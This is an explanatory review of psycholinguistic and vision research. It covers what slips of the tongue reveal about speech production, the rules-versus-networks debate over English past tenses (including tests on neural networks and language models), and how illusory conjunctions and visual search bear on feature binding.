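| | Word exchanges | Sound exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 97 | 119 |
| The two words are of the same grammatical class | 84 | 23 |
| Both are in a single phrase, such as "a hot bath" | 19 | 85 |
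| They are in different clauses | 17 | 9 |

When words changed places, they were of the same class 87 per cent of the time and usually came from different phrases. Sounds mostly moved within a phrase, largely regardless of word class. Bock and Levelt (1994) give similar figures for a later version of Garrett's collection, in which 19 per cent of word exchanges and 87 per cent of sound exchanges stayed inside one phrase.

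These facts are connected, which could make the contrast look stronger than it is. Neighbouring words within a phrase are often an adjective and a noun, so short-distance exchanges tend to cross between classes. To control for this, Garrett compared exchanges over the same distance. When exactly one word came in between, 37 of 49 word exchanges kept to the same class, but only 15 of 56 sound exchanges did, so distance alone can't account for the difference.

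Some slips fall between the two types. A speaker who meant "she's already packed two trunks" said "she's already trunked two packs". "Pack" and "trunk" swapped places, but the endings *-ed* and *-s* stayed where they were. Garrett had 46 exchanges in which part of a word stayed behind, usually a grammatical ending such as a plural or tense marker. Only 16 of them involved two words of the same class. The endings never changed places in his collection. For example, nobody said "the boying shouts disturbed us" when they meant "the boys shouting disturbed us". Garrett inferred that speakers build a grammatical frame that already contains the endings and small words, and then put the content words into its slots.

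When sounds move in a slip, the pronunciation of the words around them adjusts to fit. One of Fromkin's speakers meant "a current argument" and said "an arrent curgument". If he had settled on "a" before the consonant moved, he would have said "a arrent". English speakers can easily say two vowels in a row, as in "America is", so "an" is not just an automatic movement of the mouth. Fromkin therefore proposed that the sounds move first, then the article and endings take the right form, and then general rules of pronunciation apply. Garrett found about 20 slips that required this kind of adjustment, and the speakers had made it in every one.

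Fromkin also found slips involving units smaller than a sound. Someone who wanted to say "pity the new teacher" began "mity the due teacher". The intended phrase has no *m* or *d* that could have moved. Instead, the nasal quality of the *n* in "new" seems to have moved to the *p* in "pity", turning the *p* into an *m* and the *n* into a *d*. Of her more than 600 errors, 32 could be explained this way, and she admits that they are rare.

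When a speaker substitutes one word for another, the two are often related in meaning. Garrett's speakers said "light" for "heavy" and "written" for "read", and blended near-synonyms, as in "today's lection" for "lecture" or "lesson". He found no such connection between words that changed places. He also thought the frequency of opposites was a reason to be careful with Freudian readings, since a speaker who says the opposite of what he meant may have no hidden wish to do so.

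### Garrett's levels

Garrett put this together into a scheme with several levels. For the sentence about the trunks, it goes roughly like this:

1. The speaker has a message, which is not yet in words.
2. At the *functional level*, she chooses "pack" and "trunk" and settles their roles: packing is what she did, and trunks are what she packed. Substitutions, blends and most whole-word exchanges happen here, so the words involved tend to match in class.
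3. At the *positional level*, she picks a frame, something like "she's already __-ed two __-s", and puts the words into it with their sounds. Neighbours now matter and class doesn't. Exchanges of sounds happen here, and so do exchanges that leave endings behind.
4. She fills in phonetic detail, such as whether *-ed* sounds like *t* or *d*.
5. Her speech muscles receive their instructions.

Each level explains why certain errors go together, which a list of errors alone would not. But researchers can't always assign a slip to a level. In the nineteenth century Rudolf Meringer and Karl Mayer recorded a German speaker who said "Die Milo von Venus" for "Die Venus von Milo". The two names are in a single phrase, so the exchange could have happened at either level. According to *Speech errors*, which quotes this slip, theorists also disagree about the number and order of the levels.

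A more basic worry about the data is that most of these slips are ones somebody happened to notice and write down. Garrett rarely heard vowel errors unless two vowels had changed places, while Shattuck's ear for them was different. Many of the slips were Garrett's own or those of his closest colleagues. Fromkin said her method had a built-in fault, because many slips go unheard or occur when nobody can write them down. She counted unusual slips only if another listener had also heard them or the speaker had corrected himself.

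Recordings are a safer source of speech errors than notes made on the spot, but they yield far fewer. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues, in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, listed the slips in English conversations transcribed from tape. Levelt (1993) gives the totals for 200,000 words as 86 errors in choosing a word and 105 other slips, or about one slip in every thousand words. At that rate, finding 97 word exchanges would take a huge amount of tape. In 2019 John Alderete and Monica Davies reported that different listeners find different errors in the same recording, and that errors people note on the spot are more open to perceptual bias than those they find by replaying a recording.

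How much this matters depends on the claim. Garrett's collection can't reliably show how common vowel errors are. His finding about grammatical class is less likely to be distorted, because a noun in a verb's place ought to be easier to notice, and he would then have collected too many of the exchanges that count against him. A claim that slips tend to produce real words is more likely to be distorted, because a listener may well correct a non-word without noticing, whereas a wrong but real word stands out. Garrett saw no particular sign of such a tendency.

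### One-way stages or feedback?

Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, tested whether the two levels work independently. If they do, the process that orders sounds should be unaffected by whether a slip makes a word, and the process that chooses words should be unaffected by how they sound. But they found that sound errors tended to make words and that words involved in errors tended to sound alike. Many substituted words were also related to the intended word in both meaning and sound, as "rat" is to "cat". They concluded that information leaks between the levels.

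Suppose that in 100 slips people replace one animal's name with another, such as "rat" for "cat", and that a tenth of all animal names sound like the intended one. If people chose words by meaning alone, about ten of the replacements should sound similar. If thirty do, it seems that either sound affected the choice of word or something removed many different-sounding replacements before they were spoken. The main rival schemes differ over which happens.

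Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, defend stages that run one way. They point out that speakers produce two or three words a second, normally without error. When someone names a picture of a cat, their scheme has these steps:

1. The picture activates the concept of a cat and, more weakly, related concepts such as dog and rat.
2. Each concept activates a *lemma*, an entry that holds a word's grammar but not its sounds. The lemmas compete and the speaker selects one.
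3. Only the selected lemma activates its sounds. The sounds of "dog" stay quiet, however active its meaning was.
4. The speaker groups the sounds into syllables and retrieves or computes the movements for each one.
5. A monitor checks the result, sometimes before the speaker has said anything aloud.

Levelt (1983) argued from the way people correct themselves that speakers have little or no access to how they produce speech. They probably catch errors by understanding their own inner or spoken words, much as they understand another person's. The one-way scheme can therefore explain Dell and Reich's results. A monitor that easily detects non-words will miss more slips that are real words. Similarly, "rat" for "cat" is harder to catch than "dog" for "cat", because "rat" resembles "cat" in sound as well as meaning.

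Gary Dell's own scheme is a network with three layers, for features of meaning, words and sounds. Every connection carries activation both ways:

1. Features such as "animal" and "furry" activate "cat", and also "dog" and "rat" to the extent that they share the features.
2. All these words pass activation on to their sounds straight away. The sounds pass some of it back to every word that contains them, so the vowel and the *t* of "cat" help "mat" and "rat".
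3. After a fixed time, the network selects the most active word of the right grammatical class and gives it an extra burst of activation.
4. Activation spreads again, and the network selects the most active sounds.

"Rat" receives activation from both meaning and sound, "dog" only from meaning and "mat" only from sound. Random noise is therefore more likely to push "rat" above "cat" than to push "dog" or "mat" above it. A similar loop makes slips that form real words more likely. If stray activation begins to turn "darn bore" into "barn door", the words "barn" and "door" strengthen their own sounds, whereas the non-words "bart" and "doard" have no entries to strengthen theirs. Word selection still comes before sound selection in Dell's network, as in Garrett's scheme, but each affects the other.

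In 1975 Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay found a way to produce such slips in the laboratory. People silently read pairs of words such as "ball doze" and "bash door", which got them used to starting with *b* and then *d*. Then they had to say "darn bore" aloud, and sometimes said "barn door". Slips that made real words were about three times as common as those that made non-words. The experimenters knew what each person was trying to say and counted both kinds of slip, so the difference isn't due to casual listeners noticing only some errors.

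When all the other items in the list were non-words, the advantage for real words disappeared. This seemed to support the monitor strongly, because people can change what they check for, whereas feedback between words and sounds should work in any list. In 2005 Robert Hartsuiker, Martin Corley and Heike Martensen ran better-controlled versions. They also found that context mattered, but in the non-word lists *real-word* slips became rarer, as though people had begun to reject words where they expected nonsense. If the monitor had simply stopped checking for non-words, non-word slips should have become more common instead. The researchers concluded that feedback creates the bias towards real words and that a monitor with adjustable standards changes it.

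Another experiment tested for activation that the one-way scheme forbids. In 1991 Levelt and his colleagues asked people to name pictures. On some trials, people heard a probe shortly after the picture appeared and had to decide whether it was a word before naming the picture. With a picture of a sheep, the probe "goat" slowed this decision if it came within about a tenth of a second of the picture. "Sheet", which sounds like "sheep", also slowed it. The probe "goal" is related to "sheep" only through the sound of "goat". It showed no effect, though it should have shown some if "goat" had passed activation to its sounds without being selected.

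Dell and Padraig O'Seaghdha replied that their kind of network predicted almost no effect here anyway. If "goat" receives 30 per cent as much activation as "sheep", and "goal" receives 30 per cent as much as "goat", then "goal" receives only 9 per cent as much as "sheep", which could easily be too little to affect a response time. In 1998 Robert Peterson and Pamela Savoy made the effect easier to detect by using pictures with two good names. While people were preparing to say "couch", they were faster to read the word "soda", which sounds like the other name, "sofa". So "sofa" had activated its sounds even though nobody was going to say it. Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer explained this by proposing that speakers sometimes select both of two near-synonyms. Their proposal keeps the rule that only selected words activate their sounds, but it concedes that more than one word can do so.

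People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, make many more naming errors than healthy speakers, so their errors gave researchers more data for testing the network. In 1997 Dell, Myrna Schwartz and their colleagues asked 21 people with aphasia to name 175 pictures, which healthy speakers named correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers sorted each patient's errors into five types: words related to the target in meaning, in sound or in both, unrelated words, and non-words. They then tried to reproduce each patient's pattern by changing how strong the connections were across the whole network and how fast activation faded. Weak connections mostly produced non-words and unrelated words, while fast fading produced more errors that were related to the target.

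The network fitted many of the patients well, but Wheeler Ruml and Alfonso Caramazza disputed the quality of the fits and how much they proved. Dell later replaced the two settings with separate strengths for the connections to meaning and the connections to sound, which changed the model's account of damage but kept the feedback. In 2000, Brenda Rapp and Matthew Goldrick tested the alternatives more directly by simulating five schemes, from strictly one-way stages to strong feedback throughout, and comparing them with the errors of healthy speakers and three patients. Strict stages produced too few errors related to the intended word in both meaning and sound. Strong feedback throughout made damage to meaning harder to distinguish from damage to later steps. The scheme that fitted the data best had words send activation to their sounds before one word was selected, and had the sounds send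 a limited amount back to the words.

Garrett's main division survives in both Levelt's and Dell's models, in which a speaker chooses a word by its meaning and grammar before settling its sounds. Neither side denies that people monitor their own speech, or that more than one word can activate its sounds in some circumstances. They still disagree about whether feedback plays any part in normal speech. This is difficult to settle with slips alone because self-monitoring can remove errors before anyone hears them.

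### Where the *-ed* comes from

The speaker who said "trunked" had probably never heard anyone use it as the past tense of a verb, yet she had an ending ready for whatever word filled the slot. English has thousands of regular verbs, which all take *-ed*, and fewer than 200 irregular ones, such as "go" and "sing". Even young children can extend the regular pattern to new verbs. In a 1958 experiment, Jean Berko showed children a picture of a man who "knows how to rick" and asked what he did yesterday. Many answered "ricked".

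The psychologist Steven Pinker explains this with a rule and a memory. A speaker who wants a past tense searches memory for a stored form. Finding "sang" blocks the rule, but if the speaker finds nothing, the rule adds *-ed* to the verb. On this account, children who say "singed" or "goed" have learned the rule but failed to retrieve the irregular form in time. In 1992, Gary Marcus, Pinker and others examined 11,521 irregular past tenses from 83 children. They found that children often used an irregular verb correctly before they began to get it wrong, and that the median rate of such errors was only 2.5 per cent. This is what one would expect if children usually retrieve the irregular form but occasionally fail to.

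In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that formed past tenses without a rule or a list of exceptions. It had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and every input was connected to every output. Each unit stood for a combination of features found in three neighbouring sounds. The same connections handled every verb, so training on "walk" or "sing" also affected the past tense the network produced for a new verb.

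Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned these well. Then they added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began to add *-ed* to irregular verbs that it had previously got right, and recovered with more training. This resembled the course of children's learning, and a single mechanism produced it. If a network without a rule can make the same errors as children, those errors are not good evidence that children have a rule.

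Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long list of objections, and some of these went deeper than others:

- The errors began when the training changed. The share of irregular verbs fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent overnight, and no child's vocabulary does that.
- Of 72 regular verbs that the network had not seen in training, it failed on about a third. For "mail" it gave "membled". People make mistakes with verbs, but not that one.
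- It received only the sound of a verb, so it had to treat verbs that sound alike in the same way. English speakers say that a bell "rang", that someone "wrung" out a cloth, and that soldiers "ringed" a city.
- It could learn patterns that no human language has, such as reversing the order of all the sounds in a word, about as easily as the patterns that languages do have.

Better programming might fix errors like "membled". The problem with "ring" required a change in the network's design, because the network represented only sounds, not words or their meanings. The first objection is also serious, because the network's most impressive result depended on the order in which its makers presented the verbs. But none of these objections shows that *every* network without a rule must fail, and other researchers soon trained new networks on more realistic sets of verbs.

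### Invented verbs

Invented verbs seemed to offer a cleaner test, because nobody can have stored their past tenses. In 1993 Sandeep Prasada and Pinker gave people some that resembled irregular verbs, such as "spling", and others that resembled no English verb, such as "ploamph". People were more willing to change the vowel, as in "splung", the more the verb resembled "cling" and "fling". Resemblance made little difference to how willing they were to add *-ed*, once the researchers allowed for how odd the verbs themselves were. Rumelhart and McClelland's network, by contrast, turned "trilb" into "treelilt" instead of adding *-ed*. So irregular forms seemed to spread by similarity, as in a network, while the regular ending seemed to be available for any verb, as it would be if a rule produced it.

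Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes undermined that division in 2003, when they asked people to produce and rate past tenses for a more carefully chosen set of invented verbs. They noticed that every English verb ending in certain sounds, such as *f*, *s*, *sh* or the *th* of "bath", is regular. People rated *-ed* more highly for invented verbs with these endings than for others, even when no irregular verb was similar enough to compete. A single rule that applies equally to every verb does not predict this. Albright and Hayes still used rules, but their computer model learned many small ones, each with a score for how reliably it had worked. The model matched people's answers better than one that relied on resemblance to individual verbs.

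Networks had improved by 2018, when Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used an encoder-decoder, a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces its past tense in the same way. It learned about 4,000 regular and irregular verbs together almost perfectly, and it did not make errors like "membled". Its preferences for invented verbs also correlated with those of the people in Albright and Hayes's study. Kirov and Cotterell argued that these results removed many of Pinker and Prince's objections.

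In 2019, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater examined these preferences more closely by training the same kind of network many times from different random starting points. They found that how well it matched people varied from run to run. Even when they treated each run as one participant and pooled the answers, the match was not strong, and it was worse than that of Albright and Hayes's older model with its many small rules. A network could therefore get nearly every real verb right and still fall short of weak equivalence, because it treated new verbs differently from how English speakers do.

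Researchers have since run similar tests on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. In 2023 Leonie Weissweiler and her colleagues asked ChatGPT to inflect invented words in four languages, and it did much worse than systems built for the task. Later models may well do better, but a higher score wouldn't show *how* they do it. Valentin Hofmann, Weissweiler and others investigated that question in 2025 using a related task, turning adjectives into nouns. English has "availability" but "selfishness", and adjectives with endings such as *-ous* can follow either pattern, as in "curiosity" and "nervousness".

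Hofmann and his colleagues gave the language model GPT-J invented adjectives and compared its choices with those of two simpler models, Albright and Hayes's rule learner and a model that draws analogies with stored words. Where English is consistent, as with adjectives ending in *-able* and *-ish*, the two simpler models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. Where English varies, the analogy model predicted them better. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often particular words appeared in its training text, even in the regular cases. Hofmann and his colleagues concluded that GPT-J generalises from stored examples. Most of the words in an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown whether it was using rules or analogy.

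### Patients and the past tense

If irregular past tenses come from memory and regular ones from a separate rule, brain damage should sometimes harm one and spare the other. In 1997 Michael Ullman and his colleagues had patients complete sentences such as "Every day I dig a hole; yesterday I ___ a hole". People with Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory for facts and words, had more trouble with irregular verbs. People with Parkinson's disease, which affects parts of the brain involved in learned skills, had more trouble with regular and invented verbs. Two groups of people with aphasia showed a similar contrast. Ullman thought the results fit a memory for words and a separate system for grammatical rules.

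Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg offered another explanation in 1999. Their network had no rule, but it had separate units for the sounds of verbs and for their identities, a simple stand-in for meaning. It did worst on irregular verbs when they damaged the meaning units, and worst on invented verbs when they damaged the sound units. "Went" can't be predicted from the sound of "go", so the network needed the verb's identity to produce it. For an invented verb such as "rick", it could use only the sound. As in Plaut's network, the parts did not have the functions that the dissociation seemed to reveal, since neither was dedicated to rules or to exceptions.

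The two explanations differ over why some patients find regular verbs harder. In 2003 Helen Bird and her colleagues tested people with aphasia who had this difficulty. They noted that regular past tenses tend to be harder to say because they often end in two consonants, as "stepped" does, while rather few irregular forms do ("slept" is one). When they matched the regular and irregular forms for the complexity of their sounds, the disadvantage for regular verbs disappeared, which supports Joanisse and Seidenberg's explanation. A patient called AW, described by Michele Miozzo in the same year, is harder to explain this way. He had trouble producing irregular forms although he understood the meanings of words well. A defender of the network could say that AW had lost the link between meaning and sound rather than the meanings themselves, but the original claim was that damage to meaning makes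 irregular verbs difficult.

Both sides now give memory a larger part than a simple textbook rule would suggest. Pinker's scheme has always allowed irregular verbs to influence one another by their sounds, as they do in a network, and he and Ullman accept that people can also store common regular forms. Later networks represent which word the speaker has in mind as well as how it sounds, so they have moved away from the single set of connections that Rumelhart and McClelland used. Both sides agree that English speakers can put *-ed* on a verb unlike any they have heard, but they still disagree about whether this requires a separate operation that applies to verbs as a category, or whether enough experience of particular verbs can produce the same ability.

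## What do errors in combining colour and shape show about vision?

A speaker who says "teep a cape" instead of "keep a tape" has used the right sounds but swapped two of them. People can make a similar mistake with things they see. If a red X and a green O flash up briefly, they may report a green X. They have detected a colour and a letter that were both present, but paired them wrongly.

Such mistakes bear on the *binding problem*, the question of how vision works out which features belong to the same object. Suppose one part of the visual system detects colours and another detects shapes. Two different scenes then give the same results:

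| Scene | Colours detected | Shapes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and green square | red, green | circle, square |
| Green circle and red square | red, green | circle, square |

People hardly ever confuse these scenes when they have time to look, so vision must somehow also record which colour goes with which shape. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* points out that the brain represents colour and shape in different areas, so it is reasonable to assume separate detectors. A detector for every combination would solve the problem, but vision would need far more of them. For ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten directions of movement, it would need 40 detectors for the single features and 10,000 for the combinations.

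The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed a solution that needs fewer resources, and she tested it mostly without looking at the brain. In her talk *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, she asked what purely behavioural data can reveal about the early stages of vision.

### Searching for a green T

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people detect single features across a whole scene at once, but must attend to one place after another to tell which features belong to the same object. If so, a target with a unique colour or shape should be quick to find however many other items surround it. When only a combination of features distinguishes the target, each extra item should add to the search time.

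Six people searched cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters, and pressed one key if they found the target and another if they didn't. In the combination condition they looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. In the single-feature condition the other letters were the same, but the target was either a blue letter or an S. Because people didn't know which of the two to expect, they had to watch for both colour and shape in both conditions. Each extra letter added this much to the average response time:

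| | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |
| Green T | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |

Suppose people look for the green T by checking one letter at a time, at 60 milliseconds per letter, and that everything else takes 400 milliseconds. If they stop when they find it, the number of checks is the same as in a memory search that stops at the match. For five letters, that means five checks without a target and three on average with one:

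| Letters on the card | Target absent | Target present |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 700 ms | 580 ms |
| 15 | 1,300 ms | 880 ms |
| 30 | 2,200 ms | 1,330 ms |

Each extra letter now adds 60 milliseconds to an "absent" answer and 30 to a "present" one, a ratio of two to one. The measured ratio was slightly higher, about 2.3 to 1. Unlike Sternberg's participants, people here apparently stopped searching when they found a match, although some parallel searches would produce the same pattern.

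Search times for a single feature were nearly flat only when the target was present. Treisman and Gelade suggested that people tend to look over the card before answering that it contains no target. This is plausible, but they added it to explain the 25 milliseconds, which their theory did not predict.

The green T was hard to find because of the other letters on the card. When it appeared alone, people responded to it in 422 milliseconds, against 426 for a lone S. In a second experiment, Treisman and Gelade varied how easily the features could be told apart. For a red O among green Os and red Ns, search time rose by 20.5 milliseconds per item when the target was present and 39.5 when it was absent. For a green T among green Xs and Ts in a very similar blue, it rose by 55.1 and 92.4. The harder search took almost three times as long per item when the target was present, but in both searches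 the times still rose in straight lines, and the slopes were still nearly twice as steep when the target was absent.

Similarity was another possible explanation. A green T resembles every other letter on the card in either colour or shape, whereas a blue letter or an S resembles only half of them. So Treisman and Gelade had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. This target also resembles both kinds of distractor, but people can recognise it by size alone. The search was slower than the search for the green T, but the times levelled off as the number of ellipses grew. Neither similarity nor difficulty therefore seemed to explain why search times for the green T rose in a straight line.

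Two participants kept searching for the green T for 1,664 trials. They became somewhat faster, but the number of letters affected their search time as much at the end as it had halfway through. If practice can create a detector for a combination of colour and shape, it didn't do so here.

### Illusory conjunctions

The theory also predicts that people will sometimes combine features wrongly when they can't attend to each object. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982. They briefly showed people a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits first, which drew their attention away from the letters, and then describe any letters they had seen. Treisman and Schmidt called the wrong pairings *illusory conjunctions*.

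A wrong pairing could be a misperceived colour, so Treisman and Schmidt compared two sorts of error. If a display contains blue As and red Bs, a person who reports a red A has combined two features that were present, while a person who reports a green A has made a *feature error*, since nothing was green. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, people report wrong combinations more often than absent features. The rate of wrong combinations depends heavily on the conditions, and is up to 30 per cent of trials in some experiments, according to a grant abstract on Grantome.

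Treisman and Schmidt found this excess of wrong combinations when people's attention was loaded, but not when it was free. However, *Illusory conjunctions* points out that the two conditions also differed in how long people saw the display, how sure they were of where to look, and how soon they could report what they saw. The comparison is therefore better evidence that features can be separated from their objects and wrongly combined than that inattention causes this.

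Guessing causes a further difficulty. Imagine 100 trials with a red X and a green O, in which a person has to name the colour of the X. On 70 trials she sees that it is red. On the other 30 she misses its colour. On 18 of those she has noticed something green, so she says "green". On the last 12 she guesses evenly among red, green, blue and yellow:

| Answer | Trials | How the experimenter scores it |
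|---|---|---|
| Red | 73 | Correct |
| Green | 21 | Illusory conjunction |
| Blue or yellow | 6 | Feature error |

Her wrong combinations far outnumber her feature errors, although she never *saw* a green X. In 1996 Gregory Ashby and his colleagues argued that the usual comparison was fundamentally flawed for this kind of reason. They built models that gave a probability to each hidden event, such as identifying the letter, identifying the colour, attaching a colour to the wrong letter, or guessing. They used these probabilities to calculate how often each answer should occur, then looked for the probabilities that best fitted people's answers.

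Guessing did not explain all the illusory conjunctions. Ashby and his colleagues proposed that vision registers the location of each feature imprecisely, so it may combine a colour with a neighbouring shape. Their model fitted the results of two new experiments better than one they derived from Treisman and Schmidt's account.

Treisman and Gelade had already found that location matters when people combine features. In the last of their 1980 experiments, people saw letters for about a tenth of a second and had to report which of two targets had appeared and where. After a correction for guessing, they still seemed to recognise a target with a distinctive colour or shape on perhaps 40 per cent of the trials in which they got its location completely wrong. When only a combination of colour and shape distinguished the target, they did no better than chance at identifying it on such trials. Both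 theories can explain this, because Treisman's requires attention to a place before features can be joined there, and Ashby's requires a good enough estimate of where each feature is.

### Patient R.M.

In 1995 Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman described R.M., a man with damage to the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides of his brain. They showed him two coloured letters and asked him what he saw. He often gave one letter the colour of the other, even when he had ten seconds to look. He also couldn't judge where objects were, or even where one was relative to another. Friedman-Hill and her colleagues concluded that vision needs explicit information about locations to bind features correctly.

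R.M.'s case rules out the idea that illusory conjunctions occur only with very brief displays. It is weaker evidence about attention, because his injuries were extensive and may have impaired his attention and his sense of location separately. Ashby and his colleagues thought their model suggested a different interpretation of such patients. Still, R.M. is one of the few people who have difficulty with binding in everyday life, not just in the laboratory.

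### Feature integration theory

Treisman's scheme, *feature integration theory*, has a few components, some of which she made explicit only in later versions. For the scene with a red circle and a green square it works roughly like this:

1. Separate *feature maps* register the colours and the simple parts of shapes. They do this for the whole scene at once and without attention.
2. A map of locations records where something is, but not what it is.
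3. Attention selects one place on the map of locations. This retrieves whatever the feature maps hold for the same place, here redness and roundness.
4. These features join into one object, a red circle, which the person can recognise and remember.
5. Attention moves to another place and does the same for the green square.

People need only the first step to find a target that is the only blue item in the display, but to find a green T they also need the later steps. If attention is spread over both letters, or never reaches them, people may combine the wrong features. The scheme also explains why people easily see the border between an area of red shapes and an area of blue ones, but not a border between areas that differ only in how colours and shapes combine.

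An obvious objection is that most of the world lies outside attention at any moment, yet it doesn't look like a jumble. Treisman and Gelade answered that expectations help to combine features, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky even when they are attending to something else. Their answer is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any correct combination outside attention to expectation. The best tests therefore use combinations nobody can predict, such as arbitrarily coloured letters.

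### Why some combinations are easy to find

Treisman and Gelade asked why people in their experiments couldn't quickly find a green T by first picking out everything green and then looking for a T among those letters. Each step uses a single feature, so both should be fast. They suggested that attention can't cover many scattered places at once while leaving out the places in between.

In 1989 Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel reported searches for combinations of features in which search times rose much less with each added item than the theory predicted. Wolfe developed a new scheme from these results, called *Guided Search*. It keeps the early feature detectors and the later attention stage, but the detectors' output guides where attention goes first.

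*Medium versus difficult visual search* explains how version 4.0 does this when the target is a green horizontal bar among green vertical bars and red horizontal ones. Each item's score depends partly on how much it differs from the others and partly on how well it matches the target. A green vertical bar gets points for its colour and a red horizontal bar for its orientation, but only the target gets points for both. Attention would go straight to the target if the scores were exact, but the scheme adds random noise, so some of the other bars may score higher.

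Suppose noise ranks 4 out of every 30 distractors above the target, so attention checks them first, and each check takes 60 milliseconds. Adding 30 distractors to the display then adds about four checks, or 240 milliseconds, a slope of only 8 milliseconds per item. If attention picked items at random, the slope would be about 30 milliseconds per item. A search that checks items one by one can therefore produce a shallow slope, even if colour and orientation are not bound together before attention reaches an item.

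In version 6, which Wolfe published in 2021, earlier searches, rewards, and knowledge of where things tend to be in a scene also guide attention. All these influences feed into a *priority map*, which ranks places by how worthwhile it is to attend to them. Attention selects a new item about every 50 milliseconds, but recognising an item takes longer, so several are in progress at once, like cars in a car wash. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* describes the search as both serial and parallel.

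These changes make slopes much harder to interpret. In Treisman and Gelade's scheme, a slope of 60 milliseconds for absent targets was the time needed to check one item. In Guided Search, the slope depends on how good the guidance is, how quickly attention moves and when people give up. *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance* adds another factor, the time people spend on each distractor. Árni Kristjánsson, in *Reconsidering Visual Search*, objected to the common practice of treating a flat slope as evidence of search without attention and a rising one as evidence of search with it. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, agreed that a slope can't show whether a search is serial or parallel, but thought that Kristjánsson went too far, because slopes still limit which mechanisms are possible.

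### The limits of peripheral vision

Both schemes assume that search is slow because attention is limited. But people see much less clearly away from the point they are looking at, and large displays spread the items widely. Pashler (1987) warned that displays of several dozen items probably make people move their eyes, so slopes may not measure shifts of attention at all.

Rosenholtz (2024), in *Visual Attention in Crisis*, develops this into a rival explanation. It relies on *crowding*, the difficulty of recognising something in peripheral vision when other things are close to it. People can often identify a single letter some way from where they are looking, but if they see it in the middle of a word, the letters may seem to change order or swap parts. Her model explains crowding as follows:

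1. Peripheral vision divides the scene into overlapping regions, which are larger the further they are from the point of gaze.
2. For each region, it keeps a large set of summary statistics, such as how strongly edges in different directions tend to occur together.
3. It loses most of the information about exactly where each edge and colour was.

Rosenholtz and her colleagues had a computer generate new images with the same statistics as small patches of search displays, to find out what information those statistics preserve. When one line in a patch had a unique tilt, the new images also contained a line with that tilt. But an image based on a patch with no white vertical bar could contain one, because the statistics didn't fix which colour went with which direction. A person who has only this information can't be sure whether the target is there and has to look more closely. The model therefore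 predicts that searching for a combination is slow, without assuming that attention joins colour and direction.

The model also predicts results that feature integration theory did not. People can quickly find a cube among cubes lit from a different direction but are slower with similar flat patterns. In 2015 Xuetao Zhang, Rosenholtz and others found that limits on peripheral vision accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in difficulty among ten kinds of search.

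Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, also explain search without shifts of attention. Many researchers had ruled out eye movements as the reason search takes longer with more items, because people keep their eyes on each point for about 250 milliseconds, while search time usually rises by less than 90 milliseconds per item. Kieras and Meyer point out that this assumes people take in only one item per look. If they take in five, search time rises by 50 milliseconds per item. When items are easier to recognise away from the point of gaze, people take in more per look and search time rises less with each item.

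They built this into simulations with realistic eyesight, eye movements and rules for when to look again and when to answer. They compared the simulations with data that Wolfe and his colleagues collected for three searches: a 2 among 5s, a red bar among green ones, and a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones. The simulations closely matched both people's errors and their response times. But they depend on eye movements, and Wolfe's team had told participants to keep their eyes on a central point. Kieras and Meyer answer that when researchers record eye movements, the number usually correlates strongly with response time. That makes their account plausible, but it doesn't show whether these participants moved their eyes.

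### The replies to Rosenholtz

Most of the published replies to Rosenholtz rejected her claim that research on attention is in crisis. Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, thinks existing work can accommodate her findings about search. Poth and Poth (2025), in *Spurious crisis versus sustainable science*, think a new start in attention theory is unwarranted, and Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don’t take it too seriously*, point to progress in understanding how the brain selects information. These replies mainly defended the field, and hardly anyone defended feature integration theory as Treisman and Gelade had stated it.

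In *Attention and visual search*, Wolfe (2025) defends a central part of the older schemes. He accepts that researchers have used "attention" loosely, but argues that any plausible model of search needs visual selective attention. Some of the failures he has in mind happen when people look straight at something and still miss it, which crowding in peripheral vision does not obviously explain.

Rosenholtz doesn't claim that peripheral vision explains everything either. She considers the finding that people search faster when a cue tells them which few items could be the target, although the display stays the same. Attention could be selecting those items and excluding the others, but better decisions could have the same effect. Suppose each distractor has a 5 per cent chance of looking like the target. With eight distractors, the chance that at least one looks like the target is 34 per cent.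 If a cue lets people ignore six of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent, so they will make fewer mistakes even if they see all eight only as well as before. *In defense of attention* (Chapman, Addleman and Störmer, 2025) denies that decisions of this kind can replace selection in perception itself.

### What the results require

Any account of how vision combines colour and shape has to allow for people getting the features right but their combination wrong, because R.M. made such errors and some illusory conjunctions remain after a correction for guessing. The account also has to give location some part in binding. Treisman's separate maps meet both requirements, and so does Ashby's imprecise sense of location. Rosenholtz's statistics contain much more than a list of colours and shapes, but they also don't preserve which features go together, at least in peripheral vision.

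The claim that *attention* joins the features is specific to feature integration theory and schemes derived from it. One reason to doubt it comes from experiments in which people do a demanding task at the centre of the screen and another in the periphery. In 1998 Jochen Braun and Bela Julesz found that people could still report the colour and direction of two well-separated peripheral items. Rosenholtz thinks this was possible because the display was uncluttered. A defender of Treisman could reply that the central task left people with some attention to spare, which is hard to rule out.

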